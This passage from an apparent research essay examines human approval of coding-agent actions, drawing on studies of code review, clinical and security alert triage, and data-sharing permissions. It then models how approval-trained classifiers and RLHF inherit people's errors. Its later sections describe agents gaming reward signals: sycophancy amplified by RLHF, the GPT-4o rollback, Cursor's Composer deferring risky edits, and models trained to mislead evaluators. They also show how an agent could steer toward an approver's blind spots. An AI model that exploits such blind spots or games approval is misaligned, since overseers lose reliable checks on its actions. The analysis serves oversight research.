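Approvers may also refuse an unfamiliar request because it feels risky, regardless of how often they think such requests cause harm. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (2009), Song and Schwarz found that people rated invented food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. By analogy, `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` might seem riskier than `npm run setup` partly because it is harder to read. But Bahník and Vranka (2017) found that the effect did not generalize to new names, so it is a weak basis for predicting how people will react to commands.

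Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how people rate hazards such as nuclear power. Many of the ratings reduced to two factors. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable or catastrophic, and the unknown covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Lay people's judgments of risk followed dread more closely than the unknown. Developers are familiar with `rm -rf` and know it can destroy files, so dread explains better than unfamiliarity why players in the browser game refused the harmless `rm -rf dist/`. An auditor should therefore vary how dangerous a harmless command looks separately from how unfamiliar it is.

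*A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement* examined permission decisions, which the additive study and Slovic's did not. For 30 days, an app sampled the Android permission decisions of 1,719 participants in 10 countries and regions, along with their reasons. Participants were more than twice as likely to deny an unexpected request as an expected one. This is good evidence that surprise leads to refusal, but not that the refusals were mistakes, because an app that asks for something unexpected may well not need it.

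Practitioners describe a similar reaction to coding agents. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 67.3% said they are less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task. Some interviewees also named unfamiliar commands as a concern. These are self-reported habits, and closer checking could prevent a false denial as easily as cause one.

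The data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues is evidence against a general tendency to refuse whatever is unclear. Its participants shared "workspace name", an ambiguous but harmless item, in 88.9% of instances when the task did not require it. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time, although tasks often need such details. Parents know their child's name, so these refusals followed the sensitivity of the data rather than its unfamiliarity. Being asked about privacy beforehand may have made participants more cautious. Some refusals may also have been informed choices rather than false denials, since many people who withheld sensitive details had named that area of life as a privacy concern.

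## Patterned errors in code review and alert triage

Approving an agent's actions resembles code review, in which programmers check one another's changes before they enter a shared project, and alert triage, in which security analysts and clinicians respond to streams of automatic warnings. In both fields, researchers have checked people's decisions against known answers, for instance by planting bugs in code, and have found features of a change or warning that predict whether a person will judge it incorrectly. Many of these features have counterparts in an approval log.

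A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, a bundle of edited files with a description. Reviewers comment on it, and someone with authority over the project merges or closes it. Merging a change that contains a serious bug corresponds to a false approval. In alert triage, overriding a warning corresponds to approving an action. A clinician who *overrides* a warning about a prescription goes ahead with the order, while one who *accepts* the warning changes or cancels the order.

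### Where the bug is

Review tools such as GitHub list the files in a pull request alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers miss bugs in later files. They planted two unrelated bugs in a five-file change, one in the first file and one in the last. The 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed the change online without knowing about the bugs. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, contradicting the documentation just above the code. The other doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. The discount bug was in the first file for 56 participants and in the last file for the other 50.

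Participants found the discount bug in 61% of reviews when its file came first and 36% when it came last, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower in last position. For the shipping bug, the shares were 52% and 43%, a gap that could easily be chance. Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected one bug and had no significant effect on the other. But participants found both bugs less often when the file came last, and the experiment is too small to show that the effect of position differs between them.

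Each participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last. Of the 50 who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Participants also had the first file on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. But about three quarters said position had not influenced whether they found each bug, so an auditor is unlikely to discover this error by asking approvers about it.

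Fregnan and colleagues found that files listed later in real pull requests from 138 popular Java projects received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of lines changed. It is less clear that more bugs survive as a result. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) followed 756,814 files from 330,343 pull requests and found that the next change to a file was part of a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The overall correlation with position was only 0.02. Even that small association may reflect pull request size or file type, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position, and alphabetical order puts different kinds of file in different places.

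The last file in a code review is most like the end of a long approval request, such as the final command in a chain or the last step of a plan. A prompt's place in a series is a different kind of position, because each prompt is a separate decision. The number of prompts already answered did seem to matter for Anthropic's testers.

### What the reviewer is looking for

Instructions made a larger difference than position. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two security weaknesses: an error message that exposed sensitive information and the use of MD5, an outdated algorithm, to protect passwords. Some participants received no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of these also received a checklist, either general or short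 and tailored to the change.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues describe instructed participants as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of participants who found at least one of the two vulnerabilities tripled, from 24% to 72%.

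Participants' explanations suggest that an instruction can direct attention to security but can't supply missing knowledge. Many of those who had heard nothing about security said they had concentrated on other aspects of the code, and a few said that finding security problems wasn't their responsibility. Instructed participants who still missed the password weakness mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The checklists made no reliable difference, even when they directed participants to the weaknesses in the change. These results count only weaknesses found, so the instruction may have made participants better at recognizing weaknesses or just more willing to object.

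A colleague's comment can also direct a reviewer's attention. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers each review one of two code changes. About half saw a comment in which an earlier reviewer pointed out a bug. Each change contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type.

In one of the changes, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value, which can crash a program. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. The odds of finding the bug were 12 times as high with the comment, with a confidence interval from 2 to 68. In the other change, the comment was about an unusual input that the code handled wrongly. Of the 22 developers who saw that comment, 10 found the similar bug, compared with 8 of the 25 who did not see it, a difference that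 could be due to chance.

Spadini and colleagues suggest that a comment works as a reminder when it concerns a type of bug that reviewers normally ignore. However, the second change also contained a bug involving an empty value, and 16 of the 25 developers who saw no comment found it. Whether reviewers overlook a bug therefore depends on more than its type, and the positive result comes from a single bug. The experiment did not find that comments distract people from other bugs, but it could have missed a large effect. In the first change, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who saw no comment.

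An approval prompt's heading, description of the action and any warning can direct the approver's attention. Consistent with this, volunteers in a study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt spelled out the combined effect. A log that covers two versions of a prompt may therefore contain answers to two different questions, which an auditor can separate only if the log records what the approver saw.

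### Who appears to have written the change

*Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell et al., 2017) studied public pull requests on GitHub from 2010 to 2015. It identified the gender of many contributors by matching their email addresses to profiles on the social network Google+. Projects merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. But among outsiders, who were neither owners of a project nor official collaborators, the acceptance rate was 12.0% lower for women and 3.8% lower for men when their GitHub profile made their gender apparent than when it did not.

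Because people who display a name and photograph may differ in other ways from those who do not, Terrell and colleagues repeated the comparison with pull requests matched on measured characteristics. Outsider men and women had similar acceptance rates when their profiles were neutral, and men's rate was 1.2% higher when gender was apparent. The gap is small, and nobody judged the quality of the changes. If the matched changes were equally good, some decisions were wrong, but the data can't show whether projects refused good changes from women or merged poor ones from men.

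Reviewers' accounts of how they treat AI-written changes differ from their behavior in experiments. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. About 65% said they start out trusting AI-written changes less. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. More than half said that working through critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one.

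Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more of the incorrect revisions. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labeled as a machine's, but the machine was a repair tool that predated language models.

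The survey and experimental findings may both be correct. Survey respondents were thinking of projects in which somebody must maintain the code, and 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change. A developer judging one revision in an experiment doesn't have to worry about who will maintain it. For actions with immediate effects, complexity is probably more useful to examine than source, since a long command can hide a harmful part whoever wrote it.

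Some merges don't reflect a reviewer's judgment. Rahman and colleagues cite research on code repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. Merges made without review don't belong in a dataset of human decisions, and neither do approvals from a saved rule.

### Warnings that people override

Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) sort alarms from tools that monitor an organization's computers and networks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then did a qualitative study with 21. Survey respondents confirmed that their tools produce many false alarms, which people have to check by hand. These findings rest on practitioners' accounts and don't measure how often analysts err. The consequences of false alarms are disputed. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026)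 cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues that found no significant effect of false alarms on the centers' operation.

In the 2026 study, 12 employees of one center classified real alarms from their own workplace and explained their decisions. They classified 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct justification, so adding a "reason" field to an approval log may help less than it seems.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, clinical software sent these clinicians 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and roughly 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

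Clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when more of them were repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats. A clinician at the upper quartile for repeats (35.1%) would thus have an acceptance rate about a third lower than one at the lower quartile (16.5%). The rate was also 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

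Overrides may cause repeated alerts as well as result from them, which would explain part of the association between the two. A vaccination reminder, for example, is no longer needed once the clinician accepts it and gives the vaccine, but it will probably reappear if the clinician overrides it. AI agents can create the same loop by asking again after a refusal.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation. If repeated exposure alone made people less responsive, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Acceptance followed this pattern for only one of six new reminders, which concerned flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier trial they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36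 weeks.

A clinician's first response to a reminder also strongly predicts later ones. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% for those who had accepted it. A hundred similar entries in a log may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred separate judgments. The logged response can also differ from the final decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians who dropped an order after a warning later entered it again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. An approval log needs a similar rule for a refusal that the same person reverses a few minutes later.

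None of this shows that the overrides were mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and found that 68.2% were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that only 29.4% of 289 overrides of warnings about drugs and kidney function were appropriate.

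These percentages are shares of overrides. The counterpart of the false approval rate is the share of *justified warnings* that clinicians override, and the studies give a rough lower bound for it. Let *o* be the number of overridden warnings, *w* the share of overrides that were wrong, and *a* the number of accepted warnings. Wrong overrides number *wo*, and there can be at most *wo* + *a* justified warnings, so the error rate is at least

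*wo*/(*wo* + *a*).

Prescribers overrode about 60% of 24,849 interaction warnings, which gives an error rate of at least 32%. They overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney warnings, which gives an error rate of at least 72%. These rates assume that the examined overrides were typical of all overrides. That is doubtful for the interaction warnings, because the sample came from the prescribers who overrode the most. The two studies may also have judged appropriateness by different standards. If even part of the difference between the rates is real, clinicians' errors depend on the type of hazard.

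Timing may matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. The interviews can't show how often those dismissals were wrong, but people could respond the same way to a permission prompt that interrupts unrelated work.

### When an AI system has already given a verdict

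An approver may see another model's recommendation alongside the request. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how such a recommendation affects security analysts. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible *phishing* (attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

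The 167 analysts each classified 25 emails, five of which were malicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, while 56 others saw its verdict and a short explanation. A third group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an AI was involved. The agent had classified every email in the original sample correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and replaced their explanations with ones that fitted the emails. Each analyst received one malicious email whose verdict was "safe" and one harmless email whose verdict was "malicious", but only the group of 56 could see the verdicts.

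| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors in the control group | Errors among analysts who saw the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Safe (wrong) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Safe (right) | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 18% | 12% |

Analysts were much more likely to pass an email that the agent called safe, whether or not the agent was right. The differences for emails it called malicious could be due to chance.

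Signal detection theory helps explain the first two rows. Analysts' sensitivity, *d*′, was about 1.3 without the verdict and 1.2 with it, so the verdict mainly raised their threshold for calling an email malicious.

Raising the threshold was reasonable, because Bono had told these analysts that about 95% of the agent's "safe" verdicts were correct. They earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so the threshold formula for refusing a request gives 19 × 1/4 = 4.75 when 5% of emails are malicious, compared with 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the full set, where 20% are. On the 20 emails that the agent called safe, the error rates in the table imply that analysts who saw the verdict averaged about 18.5 points and the control group 15.7, even though relying on the agent made analysts worse at catching its mistakes.

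Analysts in the control group, who did not see the agent's verdict, caught 83% of the malicious emails it had supposedly cleared. Bono concludes that analysts need not check emails the agent calls safe because they usually agree with it, but that argument applies only to analysts who see the verdict. An organization that wants people to catch an AI system's misses would do better to hide the system's verdict until they have decided, though this would produce many more false alarms.

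Developers have already built learned approvers for alert triage. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past actions by closing harmless alerts and escalating critical ones. AACT reportedly reduces workload while missing few threats. If the developers used analysts' past decisions to identify missed threats, their count excludes threats that analysts had wrongly dismissed.

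### Counterparts in an approval log

The table matches the features from these studies to things an auditor can look for in an approval log. Where a study had no right answers to compare decisions against, the feature predicts what people decided, but not necessarily whether they were wrong.

| Feature | Source | Right answers | Counterpart in an approval log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Fregnan and colleagues | Planted bugs | Where the harmful part sits in a long command or plan |
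| Instructions | Braz and colleagues | Planted weaknesses | Wording of the prompt and any guidance to approvers |
| Earlier comment | Spadini and colleagues | Planted bugs | A warning or colleague's note next to the request |
| Apparent author | Terrell and colleagues | None | The agent, plugin or user named in the request |
| Complexity | Singh and colleagues | Correct and incorrect revisions | Length of the command and number of operations in it |
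| Repetition | Ancker and colleagues | None | Earlier requests for the same action in the same project |
| Kind of hazard | The two studies of override quality | Expert judgment | Deletion, disclosure, spending or another type of harm |
| AI verdict | Bono | Expert judgment | A recommendation or risk label in the prompt |

With detailed logging on, Claude Code's log is enough to check complexity and repetition, but it doesn't record which warnings or recommendations the person saw. To study their influence, a developer has to store them separately.

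### What does not carry over

Besides approving or rejecting a change, code reviewers can ask the author a question, request a different solution or leave the decision to someone else. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. An approver who is unsure about a permission prompt often has to answer it with a single click, so approval logs probably contain more guesses than records of merged changes do.

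Reviewers also know that their review is rarely the last safeguard. Later tests may expose a bug, and the project can revert the change. One participant in the experiment by Braz and colleagues assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Someone who expects a second check has less reason to search for every flaw, and might be more careful about an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues also had each file on screen for minutes, whereas people may answer a permission prompt in seconds. Attention that fades over a long review may not have time to fade within one prompt.

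Security analysts respond to alarms, which a tool raises after detecting something suspicious, whereas a coding agent's approval prompt may concern an entirely routine command. An ignored alarm may leave an attack running, while an ignored prompt keeps the agent from acting. Clinical drug warnings are more like agent prompts, because the clinician is trying to complete an order and overriding the warning lets the work continue.

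Analysts also usually have more evidence than approvers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found in fieldwork that analysts repeatedly gather information from several systems and interpret it using knowledge of their own organization. An approver who sees only a command and a one-line description can't do the same without leaving the prompt. Lacking this evidence may lead approvers to make different errors than analysts do.

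The code review experiments probably attracted unusually conscientious people. Fregnan and colleagues kept 106 of the 372 people who opened their experiment in the analysis, Braz and colleagues kept 150 of 522, and Spadini and colleagues kept 85 of 243. All three teams excluded people who did not finish or showed little sign of effort. Approvers who click through prompts at work without reading them resemble the people these experiments excluded.

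Several of the studies have no correct answers to compare people's decisions against, and neither does an approval log. If users refuse one agent's requests twice as often as another's, they may be biased against that agent, or its requests may be worse.

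## What a model trained on approvals learns

A model trained on an approval log estimates how likely people are to click yes on an action, which can be very different from how likely the action is to be acceptable.

### The score that training converges to

Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that a request with features *x* is acceptable. As before, *f* is the share of unacceptable requests that people approve, and *d* is the share of acceptable requests that they refuse. A yes in the log comes either from an acceptable request that nobody wrongly refused or from an unacceptable one that slipped through. The chance of a yes is therefore

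*q*(*x*) = (1 − *d*)*a*(*x*) + *f*(1 − *a*(*x*)).

Developers commonly train a classifier with a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the answer the person actually chose. If the model gives a request the score *s*, its average penalty is

−*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*),

which is smallest when *s* equals *q*. With enough log entries and a flexible enough model, the score approaches *q*(*x*).

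Suppose first that *f* and *d* are the same for every request, so that all error is random. The formula then becomes *q* = *f* + (1 − *d* − *f*)*a*, a straight line. If *f* and *d* sum to less than 1, *q* rises with *a* and the model ranks requests in the right order. Someone who knew both error rates, for instance from seeded cases, could also recover the true chance:

*a* = (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *d* − *f*).

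The sum is 1 when people approve acceptable and unacceptable requests equally often, for example by approving everything. Their clicks then contain no information about which requests are acceptable. If the sum is above 1, unacceptable requests rank above acceptable ones.

Label errors are known to preserve the ranking when error rates are constant within each class. According to *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022), the best classifier for the noisy labels then differs from the best one for clean labels only in its cut-off.

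The cut-off matters a great deal for approvals. If *f* is 0.20 and *d* is 0.01, a request that is certainly unacceptable scores 0.20. A model that approves everything above 0.5 always refuses such requests, although the people it learned from approved a fifth of them. But Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If *f* were 0.86 for every request and *d* were 0.01, all scores would lie between 0.86 and 0.99, and the same model would approve everything, including the 14% of unacceptable requests that people would have refused. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false denial, the right cut-off for these scores is about 0.989.

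Random error also makes each click less informative. At those rates, even a developer who knows *f* and *d* exactly needs about 20 times as many clicks as correct labels to estimate *a* for a type of command that is acceptable 95% of the time.

### When the error rates depend on the request

The ranking can fail when *f* and *d* vary with *x*. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate a common pattern, in which people trust what they recognize.

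| | Familiar commands | Unfamiliar commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being acceptable, *a* | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| False approval rate, *f* | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| False denial rate, *d* | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Learned score, *q* | 0.986 | 0.741 |

The score for familiar commands is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.986, and the score for unfamiliar commands is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.741. The model therefore ranks familiar commands as safer, although they are five times as likely to be unacceptable (10% versus 2%).

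The score for any type of request lies between *f* and 1 − *d*, so familiar commands score between 0.95 and 0.99 and unfamiliar ones between 0.30 and 0.75. These ranges don't overlap, so familiar commands would score higher even if all of them were harmful and all the unfamiliar ones were harmless. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off low enough to allow the unfamiliar commands also allows all the familiar ones.

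In the browser game that Wauters analyzed, players approved the harmful `npm run analyze` more often than the harmless `rm -rf dist/`, so a model that learned their approval rates would score the harmful command higher.

More data shrinks the margin of error in the model's scores but leaves them in the wrong order. With 100 log entries for each type of command in the invented example, the estimated gap between the scores would be 0.245, give or take about 0.09. With 10,000 of each, the margin would shrink to about 0.009. The log would look the same if approvers never made mistakes and 98.6% of familiar commands and 74.1% of unfamiliar ones were acceptable, so no analysis of the clicks alone can separate the two explanations.

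Im and Grigas (2023) prove a general version of this limit in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. When the chance of a wrong label depends on both the item and its true class, the worst-case error of any method that sees only those labels is at least proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. Ordinary training already achieves the best possible guarantee of this kind. Doing better requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about how the errors arise.

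That is a worst case, and some patterned errors do less damage. Suppose that for each type of request the two error rates are equal, at some value *r* below one half that may differ between types. Then

*q* − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*a* − ½),

so *q* is above one half exactly when *a* is, and a model with a cut-off of 0.5 makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that training on such labels leads to the right classifier, and that the ranking survives under a broad class of errors that also depend on the true answer. The first result is little comfort for approval logs. People seem to approve bad requests much more often than they refuse good ones, and one half is far too low a cut-off when a false approval costs much more than a false denial.

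The choice of inputs also affects which errors the model learns. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. If the model's inputs include the number of prompts so far, it can learn to be more lenient late in a session, even though a model doesn't get tired. Without that input, it learns an average error rate, which preserves the ranking of requests if the same mix arrives early and late. But other inputs can stand in for the missing one. If developers usually publish their code at the end of a session, the model will learn some of the late-session leniency toward the publishing command.

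### A predictor of data-sharing decisions

The data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues covers both people's errors and a model trained on their answers. Each of the 205 participants answered 20 permission questions, and in five of these the researchers had added data that the task didn't need. Participants could choose to always share, share this once, refuse this once or never share. Every question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

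Sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. Only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and 90% shared it in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. The errors varied with the type of data. Participants withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of the cases where a task needed it, while their decisions about meeting details matched the task's needs 98.4% of the time.

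Participants also selected the data they thought a task needed, so Wu and colleagues could compare decisions with beliefs.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

The two middle rows show another reversal, in which participants shared unnecessary data that seemed necessary more often than necessary data that seemed unnecessary. A learned approver's input wouldn't normally include what a person believes, but it does include the name of the data. If unnecessary data has a name that sounds relevant to most people, the model can learn to make the same mistake they do.

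To build the predictor, Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers, 7,563 decisions from 181 people. Of these, 5,244 allowed sharing, so a program that approved everything would have matched 69.3% of them. The predictor did much better than that when it had a person's history, matching 85.1%, but slightly worse without any history, matching 66.9%. With history from just one to four tasks, it matched 77.7%.

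These figures measure agreement with users, not correctness. For example, the reported false positive rate of 15.2% is the share of actions users refused that the predictor would have approved, which differs from the false approval rate *f*.

The predictor's 85.1% score doesn't measure how often its decisions were right. Wu and colleagues appear to have left the unnecessary data out of its training and testing, since they state that only their first two analyses include that data. But a later analysis comparing decisions with beliefs also uses it, and their description of the predictor's dataset doesn't mention an exclusion. If they left it out, every request in the dataset was for data the task needed, so the score shows how well the predictor predicts when people withhold necessary data, not whether it copies their over-sharing. If they kept it in, predictions that repeated the over-sharing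 were counted as correct.

The predictor was often more cautious than its users about sensitive data. It refused 87.5% of the payment details that users had agreed to share, and 66.7% of the driver's license numbers. Part of this may come from requiring a yes-or-no answer, which can turn a majority's reluctance into a refusal for nearly everyone. The predictor also received suggestions based on people who had answered similarly, and it tended to follow them even when they were wrong about the user. This can spread a mistake common among similar users to someone who wouldn't have made it.

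The predictor matched users 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. Wu and colleagues suggest automating confident predictions and referring the rest to the user. But the predictor did best on types of data that participants treated alike, such as fitness goals, and people who share a mistake will treat requests alike too. In the invented example, the familiar commands with a score of 0.986 would run automatically, while the safer, unfamiliar ones would go to a person. Referring only uncertain cases can therefore leave the most widely shared mistakes unreviewed.

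### Training an agent to win approval

A model trained on human approvals repeats people's mistakes when it judges the actions an agent proposes. If developers also use its scores as a reward for training the agent, the agent learns to propose different actions, and the model may be wrong about more of them.

This training is a form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments, then train the agent to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the exact solution to this problem. The new probability of each action is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/*τ*), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller *τ* means a weaker penalty and stronger pressure to win approval.

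Suppose 1% of the actions an agent might propose fall in a blind spot, where the learned approver gives a score of 0.99, and the other 99% score 0.80. With *τ* = 1/20, the weight is exp(20 × score). Each blind-spot action gains a factor of exp(20 × 0.19) ≈ 44.7 over the others, so the blind spot's share becomes

(0.01 × 44.7)/(0.01 × 44.7 + 0.99) ≈ 31%.

| Weight on each action | Share in the blind spot | Average score |
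| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 1% | 0.80 |
| exp(10 × score) | 6% | 0.81 |
| exp(20 × score) | 31% | 0.86 |
| exp(40 × score) | 95% | 0.98 |

The average score rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only predicted approval would see steady improvement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when such training makes a behavior more common. The paper studies *sycophancy*, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any behavior. A behavior's share of responses grows exactly when the average weight, exp(reward/*τ*), is higher for responses that show it than for those that don't. The growth also depends on the starting share, so reweighting can't produce a blind-spot action that the agent never proposes.

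Because the weight is exponential, a type of action can become more common even if its average score is below the overall average. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals delete files. Nine in ten of these score 0.60 and one in ten scores 0.99, for an average of 0.64, while all other proposals score 0.80. Under a weight of exp(5 × score), deletions fall from 1% to 0.6% of proposals. Under exp(20 × score), they rise to 4.3%, and almost all of those deletions are ones that the approver scores at 0.99. An auditor who checked only the average score for deletions would wrongly expect stronger training to make them rarer.

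An agent can produce the same effect without further training by drafting several actions and proposing the one with the highest score. If 1% of drafts fall in a blind spot that makes them score above all the others, even slightly, the agent will propose one of them 15% of the time with 16 drafts and 47% with 64.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new responses and picked the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on these questions as the number of responses grew, and less common on the rest.

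Shapira and colleagues trace the lean toward agreement to people's judgments. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model with no limit on its complexity, so the remaining bias can't come from too few labels. It depends on whether raters systematically favor agreement when they compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. Real training only approximates these conditions, and comparing two answers is different from approving one action. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the request judges the response, because that person may share the mistaken belief. The person who answers a permission prompt usually wrote the request too, but the conjecture is untested.

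### User feedback as a reward in practice

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

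OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its trials with users measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training, so a model that had learned to win those ratings would probably do well in the trials. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

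OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and named several possible causes, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It shows that a company can watch user approval closely and still miss a change that users and staff recognized within two days of release.

The code editor Cursor applies the method to a decision much closer to a permission click. Its Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting accept and reject decisions for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. Jackson and colleagues report that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came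 almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that people would reject. That makes the tool less distracting, but the figures don't show whether the accepted code was correct.

Jackson and colleagues also report outcomes after the first click for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In a trial with users, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Edits that stay in the project are better evidence of quality than immediate acceptance, although a bug also stays if nobody notices it.

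Cursor's developers consider reward exploitation a bigger risk when training on real use than in a simulation, but they argue it is harder for the agent to get away with. An agent that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real people want their work done and are less forgiving. Each attempted exploit serves as a bug report. The developers monitored how often Composer edited code, which is how they caught it putting off risky edits.

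The argument works for failures that users can see. Users often don't notice a false approval, and it may not cause trouble until much later. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, after testing it. If an approved command leaks a password and nobody finds out for a month, many rounds of training could reward similar commands in the meantime.

### An experiment on misled evaluators

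The blind-spot calculation keeps the approver's mistakes fixed and changes only what the agent proposes. Training might also make wrong answers more convincing, which would raise *f*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two language models that were small for the time. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. After the models were trained, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

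| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

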